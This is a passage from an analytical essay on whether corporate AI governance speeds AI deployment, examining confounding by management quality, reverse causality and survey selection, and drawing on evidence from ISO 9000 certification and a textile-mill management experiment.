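| AI | 32% | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Robotics | 40% | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Specialised software | 93% | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Cloud computing | 93% | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The first column leaves out firms that were testing the technology or didn't know whether they used it. Its figures show why three of the comparisons reveal little. For example, 93% of the relevant firms already use specialised software, so good management can hardly increase its use. Robotics is the only fair comparison, because its use was far from universal, and its coefficient was close to zero. This gives some support for a link specific to AI, but it rests on one technology, and whether a firm buys robots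 may depend mostly on what it makes.

It's also unclear whether firms that answered "not applicable" belong in the comparison. Half of the firms gave that answer for AI. A law firm has no use for a welding robot, however good its managers are. But a firm may say AI doesn't apply because nobody there has worked out how to use it, and that could itself be a failure of management. ONS found that difficulty identifying a use was the most common barrier to AI, named by 39% of firms.

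A firm that is good at everything should be productive, so productivity offers another check. Coyle and colleagues found no clear relationship between a firm's labour productivity in 2020 and its later use of AI, after allowing for management and other characteristics. Among the American factories, those that were more productive in 2019 used, if anything, slightly less AI in 2021. General competence therefore looks like an incomplete explanation.

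Tracking and targets had the clearest links with AI use in the UK. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on tracking performance indicators were about four percentage points more likely to use AI, and the difference for targets was similar. For continuous improvement and employment practices, the differences were under two points and could easily be due to chance. The estimates are too rough to rank the four practices with confidence, but monitoring and targets were also associated with more AI use in the American factories. In the UK, the link remained after allowing for how much data analysis a firm did.

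Tracking and targets also closely resemble AI governance. If a company already tracks its call centre's performance, sets targets and holds someone responsible for missing them, it has most of what it needs to monitor a chatbot. The management score may therefore partly measure the same thing as a governance survey. If so, comparing only firms with the same score would remove some of governance's effect along with the confounding.

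If the useful part of governance is routine measurement, a company that doesn't measure routinely will gain little from writing an AI policy, and a company that already measures everything may have most of the benefit before it hires any AI governance staff.

Where a firm places control may also matter. Coyle and colleagues found that, among firms with several sites, those that decided on new products only at headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that let individual sites decide. They suggest that teams close to the work are better at finding uses for AI, but warn against reading the result as cause and effect. The result fits the complaint that central approval boards slow deployment, though it concerns decisions about launching products rather than approving AI systems.

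Any link specific to AI may also fade. Coyle and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect how new AI was in 2023, when adopting it involved a lot of uncertainty. Management may matter less once suppliers sell a technology ready to use and other firms have shown how to use it.

### How strong would the confounder have to be?

Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele worked out the largest gap that a confounder could produce on its own, in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2016), a paper for epidemiologists. Two quantities determine it. In this case, $a$ is how many times more likely well-managed firms are to deploy AI than other firms, and $b$ is how many times larger the share of well-managed firms is among governed firms than among ungoverned ones. If governance has no effect, the deployment rate of governed firms can be at most $B$ times that of ungoverned firms, where

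$$B = \frac{ab}{a + b - 1}$$

To see where this comes from, let $p$ be the share of governed firms that are well managed, so that the share among ungoverned firms is $p/b$. The ratio of the two deployment rates is then

$$\frac{1 + (a-1)p}{1 + (a-1)p/b}$$

The ratio is largest when $p = 1$, meaning that every governed firm is well managed, and substituting $p = 1$ gives the formula. For the 1,000 invented firms, $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 2.8, so the ratio can be at most 2.05, and its actual value is 1.99.

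Schellman's gap between mature and developing governance, 78% against 22%, is a ratio of 3.5. The ONS predictions of 10% and 2% suggest a value of 5 for $a$, so $b$ would have to be about 9.7 for management to explain the whole gap. Even in the case most favourable to that explanation, every company with mature governance would have to be well managed, but only about one in ten of those with developing governance, which is an unlikely split.

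Comparing fully mature companies with all others gives a ratio of about 2.3, which a confounder could explain much more easily, because $b$ needs to be only 3.4. If every company with mature governance were well managed, about 30% of the rest could be too. That imbalance is still strong but believable, especially if well-run companies are also more willing to call their governance mature.

The answer depends heavily on $a$, and there are good reasons to think that 5 is the wrong value for Schellman's companies.

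| Effect of the confounder on deployment ($a$) | $b$ needed for a ratio of 3.5 | $b$ needed for a ratio of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.7 |

That figure may be too high. Most of the fivefold difference in the ONS predictions lies below the median, where predicted AI use rises from 2% to 8%. Between the median and the 90th percentile, it rises only from 8% to 10%. Schellman surveyed companies with at least 500 employees, and large firms tend to have higher management scores, so few of them are likely to be among the worst managed.

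The results from Coyle and colleagues imply a much lower $a$. If management scores follow a bell curve, their coefficient implies that AI use rises from about 27% at the 10th percentile of management to 38% at the 90th, which makes $a$ about 1.4. Questionnaires measure management imperfectly, which tends to shrink such estimates, but even doubling the coefficient would raise $a$ only to about 2. Their sample also fits better in one respect, because AI is presumably relevant to any company that employs people to govern it. A confounder can't produce a ratio larger than its own effect on deployment, so management with an $a$ of 1.4 couldn't explain a ratio of 2.3, let alone 3.5.

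But 5 may be too low once management is combined with other advantages. In ONS figures reproduced by Bick and colleagues, 2% of UK firms in the bottom tenth of management scores used AI, compared with 20% in the top tenth. These figures aren't adjusted for size or industry, and they make $a$ equal to 10. The AI users in the study by Coyle and colleagues had also spent nearly four times as much on software in 2021 as the non-users. Ding and VanderWeele's formula can cover several confounders at once, as long as $a$ and $b$ describe their combined effect and imbalance.

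Commitment to AI may be a stronger confounder than management quality. A chief executive determined to use AI is likely to pay for engineers and also to ask for an AI policy. Bick and colleagues found that differences in workforces, firms and employers' encouragement to use AI account for nearly all of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe. An ordinary management survey would miss most of this commitment, because a well-run firm may have no interest in AI.

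The surveys also measure different outcomes. ONS counted firms that made any routine use of AI in 2023 (9%), while Schellman counted companies with agents in production in 2026 (46%). The ratio between two groups' adoption rates usually shrinks as a technology spreads, since once half of one group has adopted it, the other group's rate can't be five times as high. Applying the British ratio to Schellman's companies is therefore a rough check rather than an estimate.

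Management, as the official surveys measure it, could plausibly explain some of Schellman's gap, but probably not all of it. Management, money, skills and enthusiasm for AI together could explain the whole gap, even if governance had no effect.

Measuring both management and AI governance in the same firms would reduce the uncertainty by showing how large $b$ is, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a survey misclassifies the management of one in five of the 1,000 invented firms. Among firms labeled well managed, 48% of those with mature governance deploy agents, compared with 36% of those without it. Among the rest, the figures are 34% and 14%. Governance still has no effect on deployment in this example, but a researcher who adjusted for management using the survey would conclude that it helps.

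### When hidden differences look like complements

Firms should tend to adopt complements together, because each makes the other more valuable. Economists therefore commonly test for complements by checking whether firms that adopt one practice also tend to adopt the other, after allowing for measurable differences between the firms. McElheran and colleagues used this test for AI and management practices. Another test compares the performance of firms that have both practices, one or neither, to estimate how much the effect of one practice depends on the other.

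Susan Athey and Scott Stern showed in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complementarity in Organizational Design* (1998) that both tests can fail when firms differ in ways researchers don't observe. The first test fails on the 1,000 invented firms, because their governance and deployment are correlated although neither affects the other.

They also defeat the second. Suppose that every well-managed firm earns a profit of 10, every other firm earns 0, and neither governance nor deployment affects profit, so the true interaction is zero. A researcher who can't see which firms are well managed will still find the average profits in the first column below. The second column shows the averages with 100 well-managed firms instead of 500 and everything else unchanged.

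| Average profit | 500 well-managed firms | 100 well-managed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and deployment | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Governance only | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Deployment only | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Neither | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| **Apparent interaction** | **−2.9** | **+3.3** |

Comparing the profits of firms with and without governance can mislead in either direction, depending on how many firms are well managed. Governance and deployment look like strong complements when there are 100 well-managed firms, but seem to reduce each other's value when there are 500. When good firms are rare, having one of the two practices is only weak evidence that a firm is well managed, while having both is strong evidence, so profits jump when the two appear together. When good firms are common, one practice is already a fairly reliable sign of good management, and the second adds little information.

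Athey and Stern address this by modeling firms' choices and results together, using a factor that changes the cost of one practice but does not otherwise affect the firm. A law could be such a factor if it required some firms to adopt AI governance regardless of how well they were managed, much as the US government has required some factories to collect data. If those firms then deployed more AI than similar firms that the law narrowly excluded, good management could not explain the difference.

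## Does deployment lead to governance, and which firms are being compared?

A company with ten AI systems in production has more reason to set up AI governance than a company with none. If most companies set up governance because they have already deployed AI, companies with strong governance would have more AI in production even if governance never sped up a launch.

### Why governance might come second

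Once a company has several AI systems, somebody has to keep track of them. In interviews for Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), some leaders said they had found that their organisations had models in production without formal oversight. One discovered that their organisation had no clear inventory of the AI in use.

An incident or a customer request can have the same effect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems. In the earlier studies, developers who tested whether a system treated some groups unfairly usually did so after a public incident or because one employee pushed for it. Work on explaining a model's decisions gained support inside companies once customers asked for it.

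A company may also buy governance tools because a launch is near. Deloitte points out that a pilot can run in isolation on cleaned-up data, while a production system typically needs security reviews, compliance checks and monitoring. This could explain part of the twelvefold difference Databricks found, since a customer that decided to launch would both switch on the governance tools and put the project into production.

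Governance can complement deployment even if it comes later. A company that hires governance staff only once it has many AI systems is acting as if governance is worth more when there is more AI to govern, which is what makes the two complements. Complementarity is symmetric, so further deployment should be worth more to the company once it has the staff. This doesn't follow if the company waited only because it couldn't afford the staff earlier. So reverse causality mainly casts doubt on the claim that governance gets AI into production sooner.

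### Which came first?

*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) compares organisations that use AI with those that don't yet, which is one way to investigate whether deployment or governance comes first. It uses a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance specialists, published the report with Credo AI, which sells governance software.

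| Organisation's use of AI | Working on AI governance | Has an AI governance committee |
|---|---|---|
| Not using AI | 30% | 9% |
| Not using AI, but expects to within 12 months | 76% | 27% |
| Using AI (range across five common uses) | 88–90% | 49–52% |

If organisations pass through these stages in order, most start working on governance when they plan to use AI. The share working on governance rises by 46 percentage points between the first row and the second, and by only about 13 more once AI is in use. Committees tend to come later. The share with one rises by 18 points at the planning stage and by about 23 after it. The case studies in the same report show a similar pattern. Companies often have a written policy but no dedicated staff until they make AI a strategic priority.

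The idea that governance only ever follows deployment can't explain the first two rows. But a planned deployment can lead a firm to adopt governance just as a past one can, so governance can come first without causing the deployment. The 76% is therefore weak evidence that governance helps deployment.

The 30% is harder to explain as preparation for a launch, since these organisations didn't expect to use AI within a year. The IAPP suggests they may be putting "governance first". But governance may be the reason some of them don't use AI, since a policy that bans chatbots also counts as AI governance.

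The IAPP acknowledges that its data don't show whether deployment or governance came first. The organisations in the three rows also differ in size. Among respondents whose organisations weren't using AI, 40% worked for one with annual revenue below $100 million, compared with 24% where AI was planned and 12% where AI automated processes. The rows therefore don't show how a typical organisation changes as it adopts AI.

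Other evidence suggests that employees often use AI before their organisation has a policy on it. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people. Nine in ten said that employees in their organisation use AI, but only 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. So in at least half of the organisations, employees use AI without a formal policy. Employees can start using a chatbot without anyone's approval, however, so the poll is weak evidence about the systems that companies deploy deliberately. It does raise some doubt about whether the firms in the IAPP's "not using AI" group are classified correctly, because a privacy officer may not know what colleagues are using.

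In a survey of 1,221 people that the consultancy BCG completed with MIT Sloan Management Review in 2025, nearly a third of responsible AI programmes were less than a year old, and another 40% were between one and three years old. Most had therefore begun after generative AI became popular in late 2022. BCG doesn't compare when these programmes began with when each company introduced its first AI systems. ChatGPT could have prompted companies both to try generative AI and to write rules for it, which would make it another confounder.

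*Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, by Mills, Singer and colleagues, uses the 2022 round of the same survey to argue that many companies reach AI maturity before they build responsible AI programmes, and that this is the wrong order. In the survey, 42% of respondents called AI a top strategic priority, but only 19% of those had a fully implemented responsible AI programme. This shows that most of these companies lacked a full programme, but not that AI came before the programmes that did exist. Across all companies, 16% had fully mature programmes. If "fully implemented" and "fully mature" mean the same thing, about 14% of companies that did not make AI a top priority had such a programme, so prioritising AI was only weakly linked to having one.

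Mills and colleagues also report nearly 30% fewer AI failures at companies that put scaling responsible AI ahead of scaling AI. But in VentureBeat's *Responsible AI is a top management concern*, Mills describes what seems to be the same result differently, comparing companies that have both mature AI and a leading responsible AI programme with companies that have mature AI alone. That comparison doesn't show whether the mature AI or the responsible AI programme came first.

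Deloitte's best-known figures have a different problem, which is that they compare expected use with current governance. Deloitte found that 74% of companies expect to use AI agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% have mature governance for them, and concluded that agents are "scaling faster than the guardrails". But during the survey, in August and September 2025, 23% used agents at least moderately, so use and mature governance were about equally common. Deloitte doesn't report how many companies had both, so the two groups could overlap almost completely or not at all. Surveying the same companies again in 2027 would be more informative, because it would show whether those with mature governance in 2025 had carried out more of their plans.

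### How deadlines affect governance

The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest that responsible AI work now starts earlier in AI development. Between 2019 and 2022, practitioners often described improvised testing, prompted by outside reports of bias. Since 2023, many have described established procedures, and some teams now consider bias when they first define the problem they want AI to solve. The idea that deployment leads to governance therefore fits the 2019–2022 period better.

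Some of this shift may come from differences in who took part. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and different researchers recruited different people. Vaast, however, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a general move towards taking AI ethics seriously, though a change in attitudes doesn't show when their companies adopted any particular practice.

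Deadlines can also weaken governance. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, responsible AI work often had lower priority than other AI development. Leaders resisted the work when it would delay a launch, and practitioners who were short of time checked for bias only superficially. Deng and colleagues describe a common failure in which teams leave the work until just before or after deployment. Many of these studies drew on interviews with similar people, mostly in the United States and Europe, so their findings aren't independent, but the complaint has changed little over the years.

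A 2025 survey by the research publisher Gradient Flow, sponsored by the AI governance company Pacific AI, is consistent with this. The most common barrier to governance was pressure to release products quickly, named by 45% of respondents and 56% of technical leaders.

Systems already in use therefore create a need for governance, while an approaching launch leaves less time for it. That time pressure would make companies in a hurry look badly governed, so it can't explain why well-governed companies report more AI in production. If anything, it makes that link look weaker than it otherwise would.

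Whether firms keep to their governance practices under deadline pressure seems to depend on senior managers. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management. Respondents could take low-effort steps on their own, such as protecting private data, but they needed senior managers' support to run audits or delay a product. Leadership commitment and organisational principles were associated with some responsible practices being up to fourteen times more likely. The survey was conducted once and included only people already using generative AI at work, so it can't show whether the commitment or the AI use came first.

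A committee's existence may also be weak evidence of its power. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, found that responsible AI structures differed widely in how much they influenced development under competitive pressure. A company may have set up its committee years before the committee first changed a release.

### Industries that had controls before AI

Companies with strong AI governance may also be in industries that were better prepared for AI. Mastercard's AI governance grew out of its privacy and data strategy teams, which had worked together on complying with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. According to the IAPP, the company combined them into a single programme in 2022, after almost five years of close cooperation. A payments company with well-documented data and experienced compliance staff would probably have found AI easier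 to deploy than most companies, whether or not it had an AI committee.

Such cases are common. In an earlier survey cited in IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, more than half of respondents designing AI governance were building it on top of a privacy programme, and more than 40% used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. Some of what surveys count as AI governance therefore began before the AI it now covers. This is further evidence against the view that deployment always leads to governance and never the reverse, but it doesn't mean that governance speeds up deployment. Firms' years of work on data may be what helps them deploy AI.

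But older controls don't always carry over to generative AI. The head of AI strategy at a large European bank told Deloitte that large language models "upended" many organisations' efforts to govern traditional AI models, and estimated that generative AI now makes up 80% to 90% of new uses. Deng and colleagues also found that companies in finance, healthcare and recruitment often required fairness testing on paper but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it. Regulated companies may therefore report more governance than they practise.

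Industry is easier to control for than management quality because it is easy to observe, so a survey can compare banks with other banks. It is harder to control for the reasons one bank chose to build strong governance and another did not, a problem that also affects research on voluntary standards such as ISO 9001.

### Who answers the survey

Schellman surveyed only people involved in AI governance, and 90% of them said their company had set aside money for it, according to CIO Dive. The survey therefore leaves out companies where nobody works on governance.

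Leaving out companies with no governance could bias the result in either direction. In Schellman's survey, about 34% of companies without fully mature governance had agents in production, compared with 78% of those with it. Suppose the survey missed as many companies with no governance as it included in the first group. If 10% of the missing companies had agents in production, adding them would lower the 34% to 22% and widen the gap. If 60% did, because they had no governance to slow them down, adding them would raise it to 47% and narrow the gap.

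The IAPP's sample has a similar weakness. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) explains that the association has surveyed professionals since 2015 to learn about privacy governance. A company with no privacy staff is unlikely to be well represented. Gradient Flow recruited partly through its own newsletter and its sponsor's, and excluded 35 of its 351 respondents from most of the analysis because their organisations had no active interest in generative AI.

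Survey results differ on basic facts, perhaps partly because different people answer them. The share of organisations with an AI policy was 75% in Gradient Flow's survey in 2025, but 57% in Schellman's and 38% in ISACA's in 2026. Policies presumably didn't become rarer over that year, though the surveys also asked different questions. Answers can vary by job even within one survey. In Gradient Flow's, 23% of technical leaders said their organisation had its first AI system in production, compared with 11% of people in non-technical roles.

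Deloitte's survey included only organisations that already had at least one AI system in daily use. Like Zapier's survey, it therefore missed companies whose governance had blocked all of their AI. It also missed companies that had failed to deploy any AI because they had no governance.

### Projects that disappear

In Deloitte's survey, only 25% of respondents said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. A study that measures deployment speed using only finished projects leaves out the experiments that haven't reached production, which can create a false link between governance and speed or hide a real one.

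Suppose four companies each start 100 projects, of which 50 are simple and take three months. The other 50 are difficult and take twelve months unless governance speeds them up.

| Company | Simple projects finished | Difficult projects finished | Average time, finished projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: governance stops 40 difficult projects | 50, in 3 months | 10, in 12 months | 4.5 months |
| B: no governance, finishes everything | 50, in 3 months | 50, in 12 months | 7.5 months |
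| C: governance speeds up difficult projects | 50, in 3 months | 50, in 9 months | 6 months |
| D: no governance, gives up on 40 difficult projects | 50, in 3 months | 10, in 12 months | 4.5 months |

In the comparison of A with B, governance made no project faster, but it seems to save three months because it removed slow projects from the average. C finished its difficult projects three months sooner than D and completed 40 more of them, yet governance seems to add a month and a half when the two are compared.

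Reporting the share of projects that reached production alongside the average time would reveal both errors. A appeared faster but finished only 60% of its projects, while B finished all of its own. Whether A was right to abandon the other 40 depends on what they would have done. If half of them would have leaked customer data, A may have made the better choice.

### Following the same companies over time

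To separate these explanations, researchers would need data on the same companies over several years, including companies that start with no governance or no AI. They would need the proposal and release dates of each AI project and a date for each governance practice, since a company may introduce a policy, a committee and a monitoring system years apart. For a committee, the date it first changed or stopped a release may matter more than the date it first met. BCG already asks how old a company's responsible AI programme is, so also asking when the company's first AI system entered routine use would be an easy first step.

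Researchers could then compare the change in companies that adopt a practice with the change over the same period in similar companies that haven't adopted it yet. Here are invented figures for the average number of months from proposal to routine use, with abandoned projects counted separately:

| | Two years before adoption | One year before | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopt a review scheme | 12 | 9 | 6 |
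| Companies that have not yet adopted one | 12 | 11 | 10 |

After adoption, the first group became three months faster and the second group one month faster, a difference of two months. The first group had also sped up by two months more than the second in the year before adoption, so the scheme may have added nothing. The first group was probably improving for some other reason, such as better engineers. The only way to detect this is to compare how the groups were changing before adoption, which requires at least two measurements from before the scheme began.

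The check works less well when a company adopts governance because of a launch it is planning. Its record of past releases would look ordinary, and the launch would soon follow even if the governance had no effect. Proposal dates help because they show whether a wave of projects was already under way when the company bought its governance tools. Researchers would learn more from companies that didn't choose when to adopt governance, for example because a parent company introduced the same rules at all its subsidiaries on the same day.

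## What did quality management do for the firms that adopted it?

Quality management is the set of procedures a firm uses to prevent, find and correct defects in what it makes. It is the closest long-run precedent for AI governance, because factory managers also argued over whether checking slows output. Many firms adopted it at known dates, so researchers could follow them for many years and compare them with firms that didn't.

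### Is quality free?

The older view was that a factory had to choose between quality and output. Inspectors at the end of the line rejected bad units, so stricter inspection left fewer units to sell and meant paying more inspectors, who produced nothing. Joseph Juran, an engineer, gave a subtler version of this view in his *Quality Control Handbook* (1951). He recognised that defects were expensive, but expected that beyond some point, preventing another one would cost more than it saved.

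Philip Crosby, who had run quality control at the conglomerate ITT, rejected the trade-off between quality and cost in *Quality Is Free* (1979). He argued that the real expense is doing work badly and then redoing it, so a factory should aim for no defects.

Both arguments depend on the sum of four costs: prevention, such as training and machine maintenance; inspection; scrap and rework when the factory catches a defect; and returns and lost customers when it misses one. Suppose a factory makes units in batches of 1,000, and each defect costs $10 if the factory catches it and $100 if a customer does.

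| Prevention and inspection | Defects caught in the factory | Defects that reach customers | Cost of defects | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 80 | $8,200 | $8,200 |
| $1,000 | 30 | 20 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $2,000 | 15 | 5 | $650 | $2,650 |
| $3,000 | 9 | 1 | $190 | $3,190 |
| $4,000 | 5 | 0 | $50 | $4,050 |

Crosby is right that quality more than pays for itself here, since even the most careful factory has half the total cost of one that checks nothing. But Juran is also right that preventing more defects eventually costs more than it saves, since total cost is lowest when the factory spends $2,000 and lets five defects through.

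The best level of spending depends on what a missed defect costs the factory. If each missed defect costs $1,000, because the product is a car brake rather than a shirt, the factory should spend the full $4,000. If each one costs the factory only $10, because customers bear the rest of the damage, it does best to spend nothing.

The table also assumes that a given budget always prevents the same number of defects. Crosby's case is stronger if a factory learns from its defects and gets better at preventing them. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) cites work by Christopher Ittner and colleagues in which spending on prevention lowered the cost of defects.

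Evidence from factories also suggested that higher quality need not mean lower output. In *Quality on the Line* (1983), David Garvin compared makers of room air conditioners in the United States and Japan. Products from the worst plants failed 500 to 1,000 times as often as those from the best, and the plants with the best quality also tended to produce more per hour of work. Like the AI governance surveys, though, Garvin's study compares firms that may differ in many other ways.

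### Certified companies in California

The most widespread form of quality management is ISO 9001, a standard in the ISO 9000 series that the International Organization for Standardization launched in the 1980s. It requires a firm to document its procedures, measure quality and correct the causes of defects, and an outside auditor checks that the firm does so. It doesn't set how good a product must be. Preparing for the audit typically takes 6 to 18 months, according to Corbett and colleagues. Over 560,000 sites in 159 countries had adopted the series by the end of 2001.

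Some firms do the minimum needed to pass, and auditors probably differ in how strictly they interpret the rules. A certificate is still a better measure than an executive's opinion that governance is "fully mature", because an outsider awards it on a known date.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to close than similar companies that didn't. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

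Levine and Toffel used each company's sales, workforce, wages, injury record, industry, region and the riskiness of its jobs to estimate how likely it was to adopt ISO 9001 in a given year. For growth and injuries, they then compared 471 adopters with 471 non-adopters that, by this estimate, had been about as likely to adopt. This matching prevents an advantage that adopters already had on one of these measures, such as being larger, from being mistaken for an effect of ISO 9001.

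Sales had also grown at nearly the same rate in both groups over about two years before adoption, by about 21% at the adopters and 20% at the matched companies. The AI governance surveys don't allow this comparison of growth before adoption.

But matching can't remove differences that nobody measured. Levine and Toffel had no management scores or information about owners' plans. An owner who wants to expand may seek certification as part of the plan, and is more likely to do so than one who intends to retire next year.

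Their survival result suggests that such differences matter. In one estimate, adopters' rate of closure was about 95% lower than that of matched companies, with a margin of error from about 75% to 99%. Closures were rare, so the absolute difference was only about 4.5 percentage points. Still, it's hard to believe that written procedures prevent 19 out of 20 closures. Levine and Toffel checked whether non-adopters had been in worse financial health and found almost identical payment records and credit ratings. That makes financial trouble an unlikely explanation, but the companies may have differed in other ways, such as whether the owner was about to retire.

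The closures may also mean that the growth figures understate the difference between adopters and non-adopters. If the weakest non-adopters closed, the adopters outgrew the remaining ones even though these were stronger than the original group.

The injury results should be read more cautiously, because injury costs had already been rising at the companies that later adopted the standard, but not at the matched companies. Some of the later fall in adopters' injury rates may therefore be a return to normal. ISO 9001 is about product quality, so it isn't surprising that it did little for workers' safety. An AI governance programme that mainly tracks accuracy and cost could likewise help the business while doing little to reduce harm.

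### Better procedures or a better reputation?

Corbett and colleagues compared the profits of certified and uncertified firms. They used records of 7,238 listed American manufacturers between 1987 and 1997 and found 554 that gained ISO 9000 certification and had suitable matches. In their main comparison, each match was an uncertified firm in the same industry with similar assets and a similar return on assets (operating income as a share of assets) two years before certification. That return averaged 15.7% in both groups.

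By the year of certification, certified firms had gained 2.1 percentage points on their matches. Three years later the gap was 3.9 points, but only 147 firms, all certified by 1994, remained in the comparison. When Corbett and colleagues compared firms year by year, they found no further gain after certification, so the gap probably widened because the set of firms had changed. If the standard helped, it did so mostly while firms were preparing for the audit.

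The certified firms also seem to have held their profits steady while their matches declined, which fits a standard that any competitor can adopt.

An existing trend looks like a poor explanation for the gap between certified firms and their matches. The certified firms did gain 0.7 points on their matches in the year before the comparison began, and five more years at that rate would produce a gap of 3.7 points, nearly the whole effect. But when Corbett and colleagues compared each certified firm with a group of similar firms instead of a single one, the earlier trend disappeared and the gap was still 4.1 points. Across their six ways of choosing matches, the estimated gap ranged from 2.3 to 9.0 points.

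Corbett and colleagues go too far in concluding that they can "largely rule out" the possibility that firms adopting the standard were simply better managed. Two firms with the same profits can have different managers, and a new chief executive might seek certification and cut costs in the same year. Corbett and colleagues themselves think other changes probably contributed, and suggest that certification may prompt improvements in firms that were already capable of them.

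Results from other countries are less favourable. Corbett and colleagues cite a study of the Basque Country by Iñaki Heras and colleagues, which found that more profitable firms were more likely to seek certification but did not become more profitable as a result. Studies in Brazil and Spain found little or no financial effect. Some of these studies may have been too small to detect a modest gain, but the Basque result is what we would expect if selection explained the link between certification and profit.

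A certificate can also help a firm without changing anything in the factory. In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Ann Terlaak and Andrew King treat it as a signal to buyers, who often can't judge a supplier's quality before they order. Using an 11-year panel of American manufacturing facilities, they found that facilities grew faster after certification and that operational improvements didn't account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble getting information about suppliers.

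A certificate works as a signal only if well-run firms can get it more easily than badly run ones. Buyers trust it because of this selection, so a study could find that certified firms were better from the start and that certification still caused them to grow.

Better procedures explain Corbett and colleagues' figures more naturally than buyers' trust does. As a share of sales, production costs fell 3.3 percentage points more at certified firms than at matched firms. But that share would also fall if buyers' trust let certified firms charge more, so the figures don't settle which explanation is right.

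Whether one firm's gains would extend to a whole industry depends on where they come from. Every firm can gain from procedures that reduce waste. But when a certified supplier grows by taking orders from an uncertified one, much of its gain is the other's loss, and the advantage shrinks once everyone has a certificate. The same could happen with AI companies that win customers by advertising their governance.

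### An experiment in Indian textile mills

Random assignment deals with hidden differences much better than matching does. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai and compared them with plants that received much less help. The experiment covered 28 plants owned by 17 family firms, which averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales.

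The mills were dirty and disorganised, and oil stains and broken threads were common. Checking and mending cloth took up 19% of the workforce, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary from the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action. Before the experiment, 93% of the plants that were to receive full help recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them.

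Consultants spent a month at each treatment and control plant in the experiment to assess how the plant worked and recommend changes. They then stayed another four months at the 11 treatment firms to help put in place 38 practices covering factory operations, quality control, inventory, staff management, and sales and orders. Some were as simple as a daily meeting to review defects.

Output rose by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and productivity rose by 16.6%. Defects fell by 43% in the published estimate, which IPA rounds up to "roughly 50 percent". The research team estimated that the changes added about $325,000 a year to each plant's profits.

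More checking raised the mills' output. With fewer defects, they scrapped less cloth and needed fewer people to mend it, and routine maintenance kept the looms running for longer. Defects use up labour and machine time, so inspection can increase the number of units a factory has to sell, contrary to the older view that it could only reduce that number.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from quality control alone, because the consultants introduced all the changes together. Seventeen firms is also a small sample, and their practices were poor to begin with. The mills were probably near the top row of the cost table, where a little prevention saves a great deal. A company that already has good controls should expect a smaller gain.

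The firms that received help also went on to open more plants. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2017) reports the directors' explanation. All of the firms' directors were family members, and their time limited how much production a firm could run. Better data let them leave more decisions to plant managers while still monitoring the managers closely, so each director could oversee more production. A company whose executives personally approve every AI system may face a similar limit, and good monitoring might let them approve more systems or delegate the decision.

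The evidence on why owners hadn't already adopted such profitable practices is more speculative than the results of the experiment, but the main reason seems to have been lack of information. Owners knew about common practices, such as measuring defects and machine downtime, but didn't believe they would raise profits. Many had never heard of rarer ones, such as written operating procedures. Competition didn't drive out the badly run firms, because well-run firms had too little managerial time to expand.

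So if a company doesn't invest in governance, that is weak evidence that governance would be unprofitable. Executives may underestimate the returns, as the mill owners did. They could equally overestimate them and pay for reviews that achieve nothing.

Bloom and colleagues returned in 2017 to see which practices had lasted.

| Average share of the 38 practices in use | Before the experiment | End of the experiment | 2017 |
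|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with full consulting help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Comparison plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

After about eight years, the plants with full help had lost 40% of their improvement, while the comparison plants had lost 66% of theirs. Bloom and colleagues suggest that a few isolated practices may be less stable than a full set that work together, as one would expect if the practices are complements, but they warn that the difference could be due to chance. Plants were more likely to drop practices when the plant manager changed or the directors were busy. AI governance could decay in the same way. If it does, a survey that records only whether a company ever set up a review process will overstate how much governance the company still has.

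The practices also spread to other plants in the same firms. But profitable practices can stay rare across firms for a long time. A later version of *Do management interventions last?* reports that few of the mills' practices had spread between firms, even though the mills were in the same industry and mostly in the same area.

### Small improvements and new departures

The mills were making familiar cloth on looms they already owned. Quality management may help a firm less, or even harm it, when it tries something new.

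In *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), Mary Benner and Michael Tushman followed firms in the photography and paint industries for 20 years. Process management means documenting how a firm does its work, reducing variation and improving each step. Benner and Tushman used ISO 9000 certifications to measure how much of it each firm did, and sorted the firms' patents by how far each one built on knowledge the firm had used before.

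Firms with more process management produced more inventions that built on what they already knew, both in number and as a share of all their inventions. Benner and Tushman conclude that small improvements crowd out more novel inventions. A team that has to reduce variation and show measurable gains will favour projects with predictable results, and projects using unfamiliar technology rarely have those. This was a serious risk in photography, which was moving from film to digital cameras.

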